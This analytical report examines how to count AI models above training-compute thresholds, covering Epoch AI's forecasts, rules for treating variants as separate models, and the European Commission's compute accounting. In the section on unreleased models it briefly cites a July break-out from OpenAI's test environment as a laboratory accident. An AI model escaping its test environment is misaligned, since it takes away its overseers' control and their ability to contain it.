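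Reinforcement learning makes the scores even harder to interpret. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 149 on the same index and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pre-training result. Someone relying on benchmarks alone would conclude that o3 came from a much larger pre-training run. Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models, so it lacks its usual fallback for many of the newest models.

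The remaining evidence is indirect, such as remarks by the companies. In 2025 Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars (quoted in Willison, 2025). Epoch AI used Anthropic's comments on cost to derive a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP and entered 3.4 × 10^25. For Claude Opus 4, it estimated a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 from the likely compute of smaller Claude models. It entered 1.5 × 10^26, so the model counts as above the 10^26 threshold, although a value of half the threshold would also fit the evidence.

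Epoch AI labels its figures by their uncertainty. A "confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 31, each with 90% probability. For a speculative figure of 10^26 FLOP, that range runs from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Kaplan, like McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP and that public estimates have typically been too high. He added that many used considerably less, and attributed the efficiency to rapid progress in algorithms.

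Nesov's comment on backslashN's post shows how an outsider can end up with a figure several times too large. His earlier estimate for the Claude Opus 4 series was consistent with a model that uses 650 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 120 tokens per parameter. At six operations per parameter per token, that gives about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He inferred the size from Anthropic's prices and the probable cost of running the model. After the disclosure he guessed 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7 × 10^25. Moderate changes to two numbers that no outsider can observe moved his estimate from three times the 10^26 threshold to below it.

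Kaplan's statement is limited evidence for a count. "Most" would still be true if nearly half of the year's Claude models exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and Nesov thinks that the Mythos and Fable models did, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. The statement also covers only models released in 2026, so it does not settle the figure for Claude Opus 4, which came out in 2025. But it suggests that when public estimates are wrong, they are mostly too high. Epoch AI had noted a possible reason when it declined to estimate the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from benchmark scores. The model was newer than those in the comparison and probably needed less compute to reach the same score.

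### Current counts beside the forecasts

Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP on its page, plus 22 that it believes are below the threshold but cannot rule out. The page was still online in November 2026, but the list ends in mid-2025, and Epoch AI does not appear to have published a newer count. At least three models are now estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP, namely Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and, most recently, GPT-6 Astra.

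| Date | Threshold (FLOP) | Forecast | Models with a public estimate or listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 10^25 | about 32 (hand calculation) | 33, and up to 22 more |
| Start of 2026 | 10^26 | about 10 (Epoch AI, median) | at least 2 |
| Start of 2027 | 10^26 | about 30 (Epoch AI, median) | at least 3 so far |

The first row compares the list with the hand calculation above, which starts from about 20 models before 2025 and adds 25 during the year. The two agree closely, but the 20 earlier models were in the starting point, so only about 13 models test the prediction. Many of the entries are also uncertain. Epoch AI marks 9 of the 33 as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative, and 8 of the speculative ones have no figure. GPT-4.1, for example, is on the list because it outperformed GPT-4.5 and because OpenAI had more hardware by then. Eight of the low-precision figures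 are at or below 2.2 × 10^25, so an error of the size typical for benchmark estimates could put them under the threshold.

The forecasts look too high at 10^26 FLOP. Rahman and colleagues calculated in 2024 that the largest models would pass this level that year if compute kept growing fourfold annually, but the first known one came in February 2025. When Epoch AI's staff made forecasts in July 2024, their average 90th percentile was 25 models by 2026, meaning they saw only a one in ten chance of more. Even the conservative scenario has about 10 models by the start of 2027, seven more than the three with public estimates. If Nesov is right, Anthropic's undisclosed runs account for two or three of those seven, and the rest would have to come from other developers.

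If developers train as many large models as expected but publish less about them, the count could still fall below the forecast, because the forecast covers only notable models with a compute estimate. A regulator that can demand the figures would see all of those models. For a regulator, three is therefore only a minimum, and nobody has published an upper limit for 10^26 comparable to the 22 uncertain models at 10^25.

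A close match would not prove much either. When Epoch AI lacks other evidence, it estimates a model's compute partly from the hardware its developer owns. The forecast likewise assumes that developers with more hardware carry out larger training runs. If a company used its new data centres for experiments and serving customers instead, the estimate and the forecast could both be too high and still agree. Direct statements from developers are better evidence, and Anthropic's statement suggests a lower count.

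The number of models above lower thresholds has kept rising. Epoch AI counted 167 confirmed or possible models above 10^23 FLOP in April 2024, at least 324 likely ones in May 2025 and 521 possible ones in November 2026. The categories differ slightly, and part of the increase comes from better searching, but growth slowed from more than 75% a year between the first two counts to a little under 40% between the last two.

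### Models that are not on offer

Developers also have unreleased models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, Anthropic's charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. OpenAI's chart, published two weeks earlier, includes one unreleased model from November.

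If all four used more than 10^26 FLOP, they would more than double the number of models known to exceed that threshold. But neither company's chart shows how much compute they used, and they may not be four separate models. Nesov infers from the curves that both companies probably continue pre-training existing base models, in which case several points could belong to one long run. An internal model may also be an early version of a later release, and counting both would count the same run twice.

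Epoch AI's database can include a model that the public cannot use, if the model's existence is documented. The list above 10^25 FLOP contains Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training when Epoch AI made the entry. The forecasts still leave out most internal models, either because nobody outside knows of them or, in Kumar and Manning's case, because the budget covers only models that developers release. This is a serious omission for an official concerned with accidents inside a laboratory, such as the July break-out from OpenAI's test environment.

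Counting models that developers have withdrawn creates the opposite error in a running total. Epoch AI records a model's release date but not its withdrawal date, so the number still available has to be estimated separately. In the hand calculation, developers release 95 models above 10^26 FLOP from 2025 to 2028. At the end of 2028, 66 of them are still available if each is offered for two years, and 38 if each is offered for one. Above 10^25 FLOP, the total of about 175 falls to 96 with two years of availability and 53 with one.

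These lifetimes are only illustrations, and they make no sense for models whose parameters anyone can download. Of the 81 large models that Rahman and colleagues confirmed in 2024, 38 were downloadable, mostly trained with between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. The largest, Falcon-180B, used about a fifth as much compute as GPT-4. Downloadable models have since passed the European threshold with Llama 3.1-405B, which used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta cannot recall the copies that other people hold.

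## Deciding when two models count as one

Counting released models requires deciding whether a base model and its variants are one model or several. In a hypothetical example, company A pre-trains a model, M, and releases its weights (the trained values of its parameters). A then makes three variants of its own, while companies B and C each download M and adapt it to a profession.

| Model | Developer | How the developer makes it | Compute for this step (FLOP) |
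|---|---|---|---|
| M | A | Pre-training | 8 × 10^25 |
| M-chat | A | Post-training of M as a chat assistant | 2 × 10^24 |
| M-reason | A | Post-training of M to reason at length | 3 × 10^25 |
| M-mini | A | Distillation of M into a smaller model | 6 × 10^24 |
| M-law | B | Fine-tuning of M for legal work | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| M-med | C | Fine-tuning of M for medical work | 10^23 |

All six releases in the example depend on M's pre-training run. They could count as anywhere from one to six models.

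### Five possible rules

Counting pre-training runs gives one model, or two if M-mini has its own run. A run the size of M's occupies thousands of chips for months, so A would struggle to hide it or split it into smaller pieces. The rule also counts each run's compute only once, which suits a forecast that divides up a compute budget. But it leaves out M-reason, even if M-reason can do things that M cannot.

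Counting every distinct set of weights gives six. The test is exact, because a computer can quickly check whether two sets of weights are identical. But almost any change to a model produces new weights. A compressed copy of M would be a seventh model, and a model updated every night with data from its users would add 365 models a year.

A count of named releases also gives six. Anyone can make it from public announcements, and it matches the products that people use and test. However, it depends on names the developer chooses. The count would fall to five if A sold M-chat and M-reason as two modes of one assistant, and it would stay at six if A improved M-chat without renaming it. A law that attached duties to each name would give developers a reason to use fewer names.

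A product family is everything a developer presents as one generation, plus what others build on it. The example contains one family. Counting by family suits questions about competition, and it could save paperwork because members of a family share much of their training. But B uses 320 times as much compute on M-law as C uses on M-med, and a single entry for the family hides both. A also has little control over what B and C do with M, so it could hardly take responsibility for the whole family.

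The last option is to count a variant as new only if it behaves differently enough from the original. This best fits the reason for regulating models, since the risk depends on what a model does. But it requires testing both models and deciding how much difference is enough, and nobody knows the result until training is over. Forecasters also have no historical count of this kind to extrapolate from.

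### Epoch AI's rule

Epoch AI counts distinct training runs above the chosen threshold and ignores post-training, so it counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model. It also counts OpenAI's GPT-4o once. In the invented example, M, M-chat, M-reason, M-law and M-med would together count as one model.

Epoch AI does not count a base model's post-trained variants separately because there may be many of them and it considers them difficult to track. It acknowledges that some variants could be significant in their own right and that a law might count each deployed variant separately. It says that forecasting the number of variants would need further research.

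Epoch AI's database names a base model for 709 of its 3,731 entries, so 19% are known fine-tunes of another model. Only 260 entries have a figure for fine-tuning compute. The 19% is not an estimate of how common variants are in general, because most small fine-tunes never attract enough attention to enter the database. There appears to be no published average for the number of variants per base model.

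The database also combines some models that had separate pre-training runs. When a family has several sizes, Epoch AI prefers the version that used the most compute and adds the others only if they are notable themselves. Meta, for example, used 3.3 million chip-hours to pre-train the Llama 2 family, with 1.72 million going to the largest model and the rest to smaller versions that a strict count of runs would include. Combining models lowers the count at lower thresholds but probably matters little near the frontier, where the smaller versions often fall below the threshold anyway.

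V3 dates from the period when post-training still took little computation. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours and post-training took 5,000, less than 0.2% of the 2.788 million total. Counting the post-trained V3 as a second model would have doubled the count for very little extra computation.

### Variants that cost more than their base model

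The proportions can now be reversed. Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor, released its Composer 2 model in March 2026. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a downloadable model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor continued the pre-training on a dataset of mostly code, then used large-scale reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

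A Cursor vice-president said that the base model, Moonshot's Kimi, accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot. Cursor had a motive to stress its own contribution, since it confirmed the model's origin only after users had found references to Kimi and asked for an explanation.

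Composer 2.5 followed in May and started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, or saved set of weights, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. The newsletter article *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's own share of the compute at 85%, which would be almost six times the base model's share. Kimi K2.5 and both Composer models are still one model under a strict count of pre-training runs.

Epoch AI excludes post-training but does not specify how to treat continued pre-training, so its wording also allows a different answer. If any amount of continued pre-training made a new model, DeepSeek-V3.1 would also qualify. DeepSeek made it by training V3 on another 840 billion tokens, less than 6% of the 14.8 trillion in the original run. A workable rule would need a minimum size for the additional training, such as the one in the European Commission's one-third rule.

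The same problem may affect OpenAI and Anthropic. If Nesov is right about their continued pre-training, the number of new runs could stay flat while both companies keep releasing stronger models.

Counting models by pre-training run also requires knowing where each model came from. Before Cursor confirmed that it had used Kimi, an outsider could easily have counted Composer 2 as a separate run.

### Distilled, merged and compressed models

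Distillation determines what a model learns from, but not which weights it starts with. A could give M-mini random starting weights and train it on M's outputs, which would be a separate training run. A could also remove parts of M and repair the damage with further training, which looks more like post-training. The two versions might behave alike, but a count of training runs would include only the first.

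Models can contribute to each other's development, which a family tree with one parent per model cannot represent. For example, DeepSeek made R1 from V3's base model, but it also distilled reasoning ability from R1-series models into the post-trained V3.

Developers also merge models. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) reports that the company combined its V2 Chat and Coder V2 models into V2.5 in September 2024. Both old names then pointed to the new model. The merger added one to the total number of releases but reduced the number of models on offer from two to one.

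DeepSeek now also combines models during development. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on its next generation, describes training separate expert models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilling them into one. Each expert has its own weights, so a rule based on weights must specify whether a developer's internal models count.

One release can also contain several separately trained parts. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with an image-processing network that DeepSeek trained from scratch. After the main pre-training run, DeepSeek also trained a component that speeds up text generation. Users receive all of this as one model, so counting the parts separately would be strange.

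Compression causes the opposite problem, since it creates a new set of weights without changing the model's behaviour much. Nvidia published a copy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash that stores the weights with fewer bits. The copy scored 0.655 on a test of reasoning over long documents, compared with 0.658 for the original, and the scores on three other tests differed by at most 0.007. Counting by weights or by name adds a model, although users would struggle to tell the two apart.

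### Names that hide changes

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much training has taken place. DeepSeek made V3.2 by continuing to train V3.1-Terminus, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). But V4.1-Flash has a new architecture, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 45 trillion tokens. Someone who treated every change after the decimal point as an update would miss V4.1-Flash's pre-training run.

Some substantial updates do not change the version number. On 17 October 2026, DeepSeek replaced the weights of V4.1-Flash but kept the name customers use to call it. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model, describes the change as a minor update with the same architecture, but the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, rose from 31.2 to 42.3. In 2025, DeepSeek had given V3.1-Terminus its own name, although that update kept V3.1's capabilities and mainly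 fixed faults such as mixing Chinese and English.

The same name can also refer to different models over time. Between December 2024 and July 2026, "deepseek-chat" referred to seven models in turn, from V3 to V4-Flash. For part of that time, "deepseek-reasoner" was a second name for the same model in its reasoning mode. A count based on names would have counted that one set of weights as two models and missed most of the replacements.

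OpenAI's Daybreak, a service for cybersecurity specialists, has two access tiers. One offers general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). The service uses names such as "daybreak-blue-latest", which suggests that OpenAI can replace the model behind a name with a newer one. Counting Daybreak as a model would therefore duplicate models already on the list.

### DeepSeek's releases in 2025 and 2026

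DeepSeek's records are detailed enough to count its releases under several rules. From January 2025 to October 2026, the company offered 15 new models or updates through its API, the interface that lets other software use them.

| Pre-training run | Releases in 2025 | Releases in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| V3 (first released in December 2024) | R1, V3-0324, R1-0528, V3.1, V3.1-Terminus, V3.2-Exp, V3.2, V3.2-Speciale | None |
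| V4-Flash | None | V4-Flash preview, V4-Flash-0731, V4-Flash-Vision-Exp |
| V4-Pro | None | V4-Pro preview, V4-Pro final version |
| V4.1-Flash | None | V4.1-Flash, V4.1-Flash-1017 |

DeepSeek states that it repeated only the post-training for V4-Flash-0731. The table assumes the same for the final V4-Pro. It also groups the vision model with V4-Flash, because the two share a name and perform about equally well on text.

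| Counting rule | 2025 | 2026 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each set of weights released | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Each pre-training run behind the releases | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Each product family | 1 | 1 | 2 |

V4-Pro and V4-Flash count as two runs because DeepSeek pre-trained them separately, on 33 trillion and 32 trillion tokens. The two families are V3, which includes R1, and V4. Counting three families would also be defensible, since DeepSeek describes V4.1-Flash as the smallest member of a new architecture family.

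The counting rule affects the trend as well as the total. DeepSeek's releases fell from eight to seven, but its new pre-training runs rose from zero to three because V3's run belongs to 2024. A forecaster who wanted to include variants would therefore need a new growth rate, rather than just multiplying Epoch AI's result by an average number of variants.

That average would also be unstable. Including V3, the four runs produced 16 releases, an average of four each. V3 accounts for nine of them, while the later runs have produced two or three each so far and may produce more. The figures also omit compressed copies and fine-tunes by other companies. One developer is too small a sample for an industry-wide estimate, but the range of two to nine suggests that a count including variants could easily be several times larger than a count of runs.

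### Measuring a change in behaviour

Post-training can change how a model ranks among its developer's other models. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, a news article, reports that new fine-tuning lifted V4-Flash past the larger V4-Pro on independent tests. Epoch AI's rule would count the two versions of V4-Flash as one model, but a rule based on behaviour might count them as two if a regulator could measure the difference.

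*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. The researchers wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The Commission published it in October 2025 as one of six studies by outside experts, whose work also informed its guidelines for model providers. The study presents the researchers' own views and does not set policy.

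Their preferred method compares capability profiles. A profile gives a model's level in each of four broad cognitive domains, based on how well it handles tasks of increasing difficulty. The distance between two profiles is

d = |O₁ − A₁| + |O₂ − A₂| + |O₃ − A₃| + |O₄ − A₄|

where O stands for the original model's level in each domain and A for the altered model's. If d exceeds a chosen threshold, the altered model counts as new.

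Suppose one update raises M by half a level in the first domain and a second update raises it by half a level in another. Each update moves M a distance of 0.5, and together they move it a distance of 1. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this measure partly because successive changes add up, as long as later updates do not reverse earlier ones. They also considered using only the largest difference in any one domain, but that measure would still be 0.5 after both updates.

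In this example, the count depends on which earlier version each update is compared with. With a threshold of 0.75, neither update counts as a new model when compared with the version just before it, but the second does when compared with the original M. If a regulator always compared updates with the previous version, a developer could transform a model in small steps without ever adding to the count.

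The other direct method compares the answers that two models give to individual multiple-choice questions. It uses a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probability agreement), which Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that the models choose the same option. Expected agreement is that average for two independent models with the same accuracy. The result lies between −1 and 1, where 0 means no more agreement than chance.

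Suppose two models each give the correct option an average probability of 80% on questions with four options. By chance, they would both be right 64% of the time and make the same mistake about 1.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is about 0.653. If they actually agree 90% of the time, the score is (0.9 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71.

Two identical models can get a low score. The formula treats each answer as an independent draw, so a model that is unsure of its answers scores below 1 against an exact copy of itself. If it gave the correct option a probability of 80% on every question and split the rest evenly among the other options, it would score 0 against its copy. A regulator would have to compare the original with itself first to know what an unchanged model scores.

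CAPA works best with the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, which a developer may not disclose. A version that uses only the chosen answers is less informative. Nobody has tested the proposed extension to questions without fixed options. The result also depends heavily on which questions the tester selects.

The two methods can disagree about the same pair of models. M-med and M could have identical capability profiles but get different questions right. Or a variant could match M on every question up to a certain difficulty and do far better on harder ones. In that case, CAPA might show only a small change, while the profile would show a large one. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because general-purpose models are supposed to handle a wide range of tasks, and because regulators could reuse the tests that establish whether a model is general-purpose.

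A profile still misses some changes that matter for safety. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies can change while its capabilities stay the same. If C trained M-med to stop refusing dangerous requests, the model's profile might barely change even though the risk had increased. They suggest adding a profile of these tendencies but leave the details to future work.

Testers must also decide how to treat a model's settings. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count better prompts, added tools or different ways of sampling answers as changes to the model itself. The same reasoning would apply to DeepSeek-V3.1's two modes, which share one set of weights. But a tester who compared one model's quick mode with another's reasoning mode could mistake a change of setting for a new model.

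### Predicting the change without testing

Testing every variant would be expensive, so the study also discusses proxies: the cost of a modification, the compute and data it used, the variety of that data, and the strength of the change. Strength could mean the number of altered parameters or the number of bits removed by compression. A regulator could measure these proxies in absolute terms or relative to the original model's size or training cost.

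No proxy works equally well for every kind of modification. Compute is relevant to fine-tuning and distillation, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it inapplicable to quantisation, the type of compression Nvidia used. Some fine-tuning methods adjust only a small set of added parameters and need much less compute than others. Adding knowledge or skills to a model is also much harder than removing them, so C's 10^23 FLOP might be enough to remove M's knowledge of a subject but too little to add knowledge of a new one.

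The study proposes experiments to find out which proxies predict a change in behaviour. Researchers would pick one method of modification, apply it at different strengths to several models, and measure how much each model's capability profile changed. To test quantisation, they would compress GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B to 8, 6 and 4 bits. If the number of bits reliably predicted the change in behaviour, a limit on that change could be expressed as a minimum number of bits.

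Pacchiardi and colleagues did not run these experiments. The suggested models are old and far smaller than current frontier models, so a limit based on them might not apply to frontier models. DeepSeek's updates would be a more relevant test, but the company publishes their benchmark scores without saying how much compute went into each update.

The study also does not propose a threshold for when a modified model counts as new. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard that as mainly a policy choice, which may first require data on how many modified models would count as new under each possible threshold. They did not have such data.

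## Adding up the training compute of each model

Even if M-reason counts as a separate model, its training compute depends on which stages are included. The total is 8 × 10^25 FLOP for M's pre-training alone and 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP with post-training added, so M-reason passes a threshold of 10^26 FLOP only if post-training counts.

### Measuring one stage of training

A developer can measure a stage of training by counting operations, with the formula used earlier for Llama 2:

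training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If M has 500 billion parameters and A trains it on 26.7 trillion tokens, pre-training takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2.67 × 10^13), or about 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The alternative is to start from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Suppose A uses 26,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and utilisation, the share of that speed achieved in practice, is 40%. The training compute is 26,000 × (7.78 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4, again about 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

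Outsiders rarely know the utilisation, which Epoch AI says is typically 30–50% for large training runs. Over that range, the estimate for M runs from 6 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, so even someone who knew exactly which chips A used, and for how long, could not be sure that pre-training alone stayed below 10^26 FLOP. A wrong guess about the number format can also double the estimate, because chips typically work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

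Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their network for each token, so the formula for counting operations should include only the active parameters. Kimi K2.5, the base model of Composer 2, has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token. Entering the full number would overstate its training compute more than thirtyfold.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) examine both methods in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, another of the six expert studies the Commission published in October 2025. For 23 models with enough published detail, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. For Llama 3.1-405B, the simple formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the 4.06 × 10^25 from a calculation that allowed for the extra work of processing long texts.

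Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both a hardware-based estimate and a count of operations, and that regulators use the average. They specify the geometric mean in the main text and the harmonic mean in the annex, but when the estimates differ by a typical factor of 1.4, the two means differ by just over 1%. If regulators had to choose one method, Erben and colleagues would favour the hardware-based one, because chip records reveal less about a model's design and cover any training technique. Epoch AI prefers to count operations, which avoids having to guess the hardware utilisation.

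Chip records show the total work done on a cluster, but they cannot be used to separate two processes that share a chip. This is a drawback when a rule includes some kinds of computation and excludes others. Erben and colleagues therefore advise against excluding specific techniques, although the Commission's rules exclude several.

### What the Commission counts

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contains the rules for adding up a model's training compute. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, a developer should generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For other general-purpose models, the annex counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters.

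The table compares the broader measure with the figure that Epoch AI records as a model's training compute.

| Computation | European Commission | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Included | Included |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Recorded in a separate field |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Included, with discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Excluded | Not mentioned |
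| Earlier training of weights that the developer reuses or merges | Included | Included for pre-trained base models |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Evaluation and safety testing | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | Excluded | Not mentioned |

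The Commission excludes testing from a model's training compute because it only diagnoses the model, and exploratory research because it improves the model only through what people learn from it. The compute used to generate public synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell that data from other public data. The annex also exempts calculations that a chip repeats to save memory. Developers working from chip records have to subtract these repeated calculations, but the operation-counting formula never includes them. The Commission expects to change the list of exemptions as technology evolves.

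Most of the difference from Epoch AI's figure comes from post-training and synthetic data. Adding Epoch AI's two fields would give a total closer to the European measure, but few Epoch AI entries include a figure for fine-tuning. A forecast based on Epoch AI's main field could therefore place M-reason below 10^26 FLOP when a regulator using the European rules would place it above.

The annex does not specify how to count the compute of merged models. Suppose A merges M-chat and M-reason into one model. Adding their full totals gives 1.92 × 10^26 FLOP but counts M's pre-training twice. Erben and colleagues would count the shared base once, which gives 1.12 × 10^26. They are more lenient with a mixture of experts built from separately trained models, for which they would count only the largest model's compute. For ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, that gives 10^25, while the Commission's rule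 on reused weights suggests using the sum, 10^26. They concede that their approach could let a developer hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

### A 30% margin of error

Developers may use any method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The Commission allows this margin partly because some developers have to estimate before training is complete.

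The margin is wide enough to change whether a model near a threshold counts as above it. If a model's true total is 10^25 FLOP, its developer could report anything from about 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 and stay within the margin. A developer could report the lower figure in good faith, and the model would then not be presumed to pose systemic risk.

The choice of method alone can put a developer's estimate outside the permitted margin of error. When the two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 and the higher one is right, reporting the lower one gives an error of 40% of the reported figure, which is too large. If the lower one is right, reporting the higher one gives an error of 29%, which is acceptable. A developer that calculates only one estimate will not know which case applies.

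Erben and colleagues propose a different tolerance, under which developers could skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together use less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asks for it. M-chat's post-training would qualify because it is 2.4% of the model's total, but M-reason's would not, at 27%. A model with 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP of tracked compute could have a true total of almost 1.06 × 10^26, so this rule could also leave out the operations that take a model over a threshold.

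### Synthetic data and distillation

M-mini, the smaller model that A distils from M, takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If A also uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to generate training data that it keeps private, the Commission's total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold. The 8 × 10^25 FLOP used for M does not count, because M is only the parent model.

At two operations per parameter, M needs 10^12 FLOP to generate a token, so 5 × 10^24 FLOP produces 5 trillion tokens. If A keeps only the best tenth, counting just those tokens would add 5 × 10^23 FLOP and leave M-mini at 6.5 × 10^24, well below the threshold. M-mini is therefore presumed to have systemic risk only because the rule also counts discarded samples.

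That rule may be hard to apply, because the Commission excludes failed data-generation experiments whose results the developer discards. A could describe some of its rejected batches as experiments, and an outsider would have trouble proving otherwise. A could also publish the data, which would lower M-mini's total back to 6 × 10^24 FLOP without changing the model, although A's competitors could then use the data too.

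Erben and colleagues would leave the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data out of a model's total. Such a dataset keeps its value after one model has trained on it, as a collection of human writing does, and a developer that buys it may not know how much compute produced it. They also warn against treating companies that generate their own data differently from those that buy it. However, they acknowledge that a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Including it also closes a loophole, because a developer could otherwise move compute from training into data generation and report a smaller total.

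They make an exception for data that depends on the model's current state during training, such as the answers it produces during reinforcement learning. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and 10^11 to train on it. A total that left out the compute used to generate moves would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

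How A builds M-mini affects its compute total even more than how A treats the data. If A starts from a cut-down copy of M instead of random weights, M's 8 × 10^25 FLOP also counts, because it went into training those weights, and M-mini's total rises to 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Two small models that behave almost identically could therefore differ more than eightfold in their official compute.

### How much compute post-training uses

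Erben and colleagues estimate that post-training made up about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's training compute, far above the 1% or so that was once usual. They say they probably would not have predicted this shift a year earlier.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives an unusually detailed breakdown for Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger base model has 32 billion parameters and two variants, Instruct for following instructions and Think for reasoning at length. The table shows the final training run for Think.

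| Stage | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1,050,287 |
| Further training on selected data and long texts | 52,555 |
| Fine-tuning on examples of reasoning | 18,070 |
| Training on preferred answers | 661 |
| Reinforcement learning: generating answers | 68,500 |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | 27,400 |

The last four stages make up post-training and took 9.4% of the chip-hours. Post-training took about 2% for Instruct, so its share can differ greatly even between two variants of one base model.

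Chip-hours overstate the amount of computation in reinforcement learning. The update stage processed 18.7 billion tokens. By the standard formulas, generating those tokens and training on them took about 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP. That is 0.4% of the 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP used in pre-training, although reinforcement learning used 9% as many chip-hours. The true share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher, because the formulas ignore discarded answers and the extra computation that long texts require. But Morrison and colleagues report that the chips updating the model sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for new answers.

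In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume lower utilisation for reinforcement learning (5–20%) than for pre-training (15–35%). The difference could decide whether M-reason reaches the 10^26 FLOP threshold. If an analyst calculated its 3 × 10^25 FLOP of post-training from chip-hours at 40% utilisation, but actual utilisation was 10%, post-training used only 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. M-reason's total would then be 8.75 × 10^25 FLOP, below the threshold.

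The most extreme reports come from Cursor. *Introducing Composer 1.5* says that Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold from the previous version, and that post-training used more compute than the base model's pre-training. Later reports of a 75% share for Composer 2 and 85% for Composer 2.5 fit this trend. But Cursor does not say whether it is comparing operations, chip-hours or money, and the Olmo figures suggest that this could make a large difference. If the 75% share holds for operations, Cursor-style training would use three times the base model's compute, so a base model of only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP could reach 10^26.

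It is unclear whether general-purpose models will follow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments on how to divide a fixed amount of compute. For a model with only 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. Larger models gained little from extra reinforcement learning, and some got slightly worse. Even the larger models were probably tiny by commercial standards, so these results are weak evidence about the best split for a frontier model.

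There is even less evidence on synthetic data. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues report that generating data took about 4.9 million chip-hours, over three times the 1.5 million used for all the final training runs. The two used different types of chips, so the hours are not directly comparable. Still, data generation was clearly a large part of the project, and whether it would count under the European rules depends on whether the developer published the data.

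### Experiments and failed runs

Excluding exploratory research leaves out most of what developers spend on computing for research. Morrison and colleagues found that 82% of the chip-hours for Olmo 3, not counting data generation, went to experiments, failed runs and tests of different settings. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. They found shares of 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock exchange.

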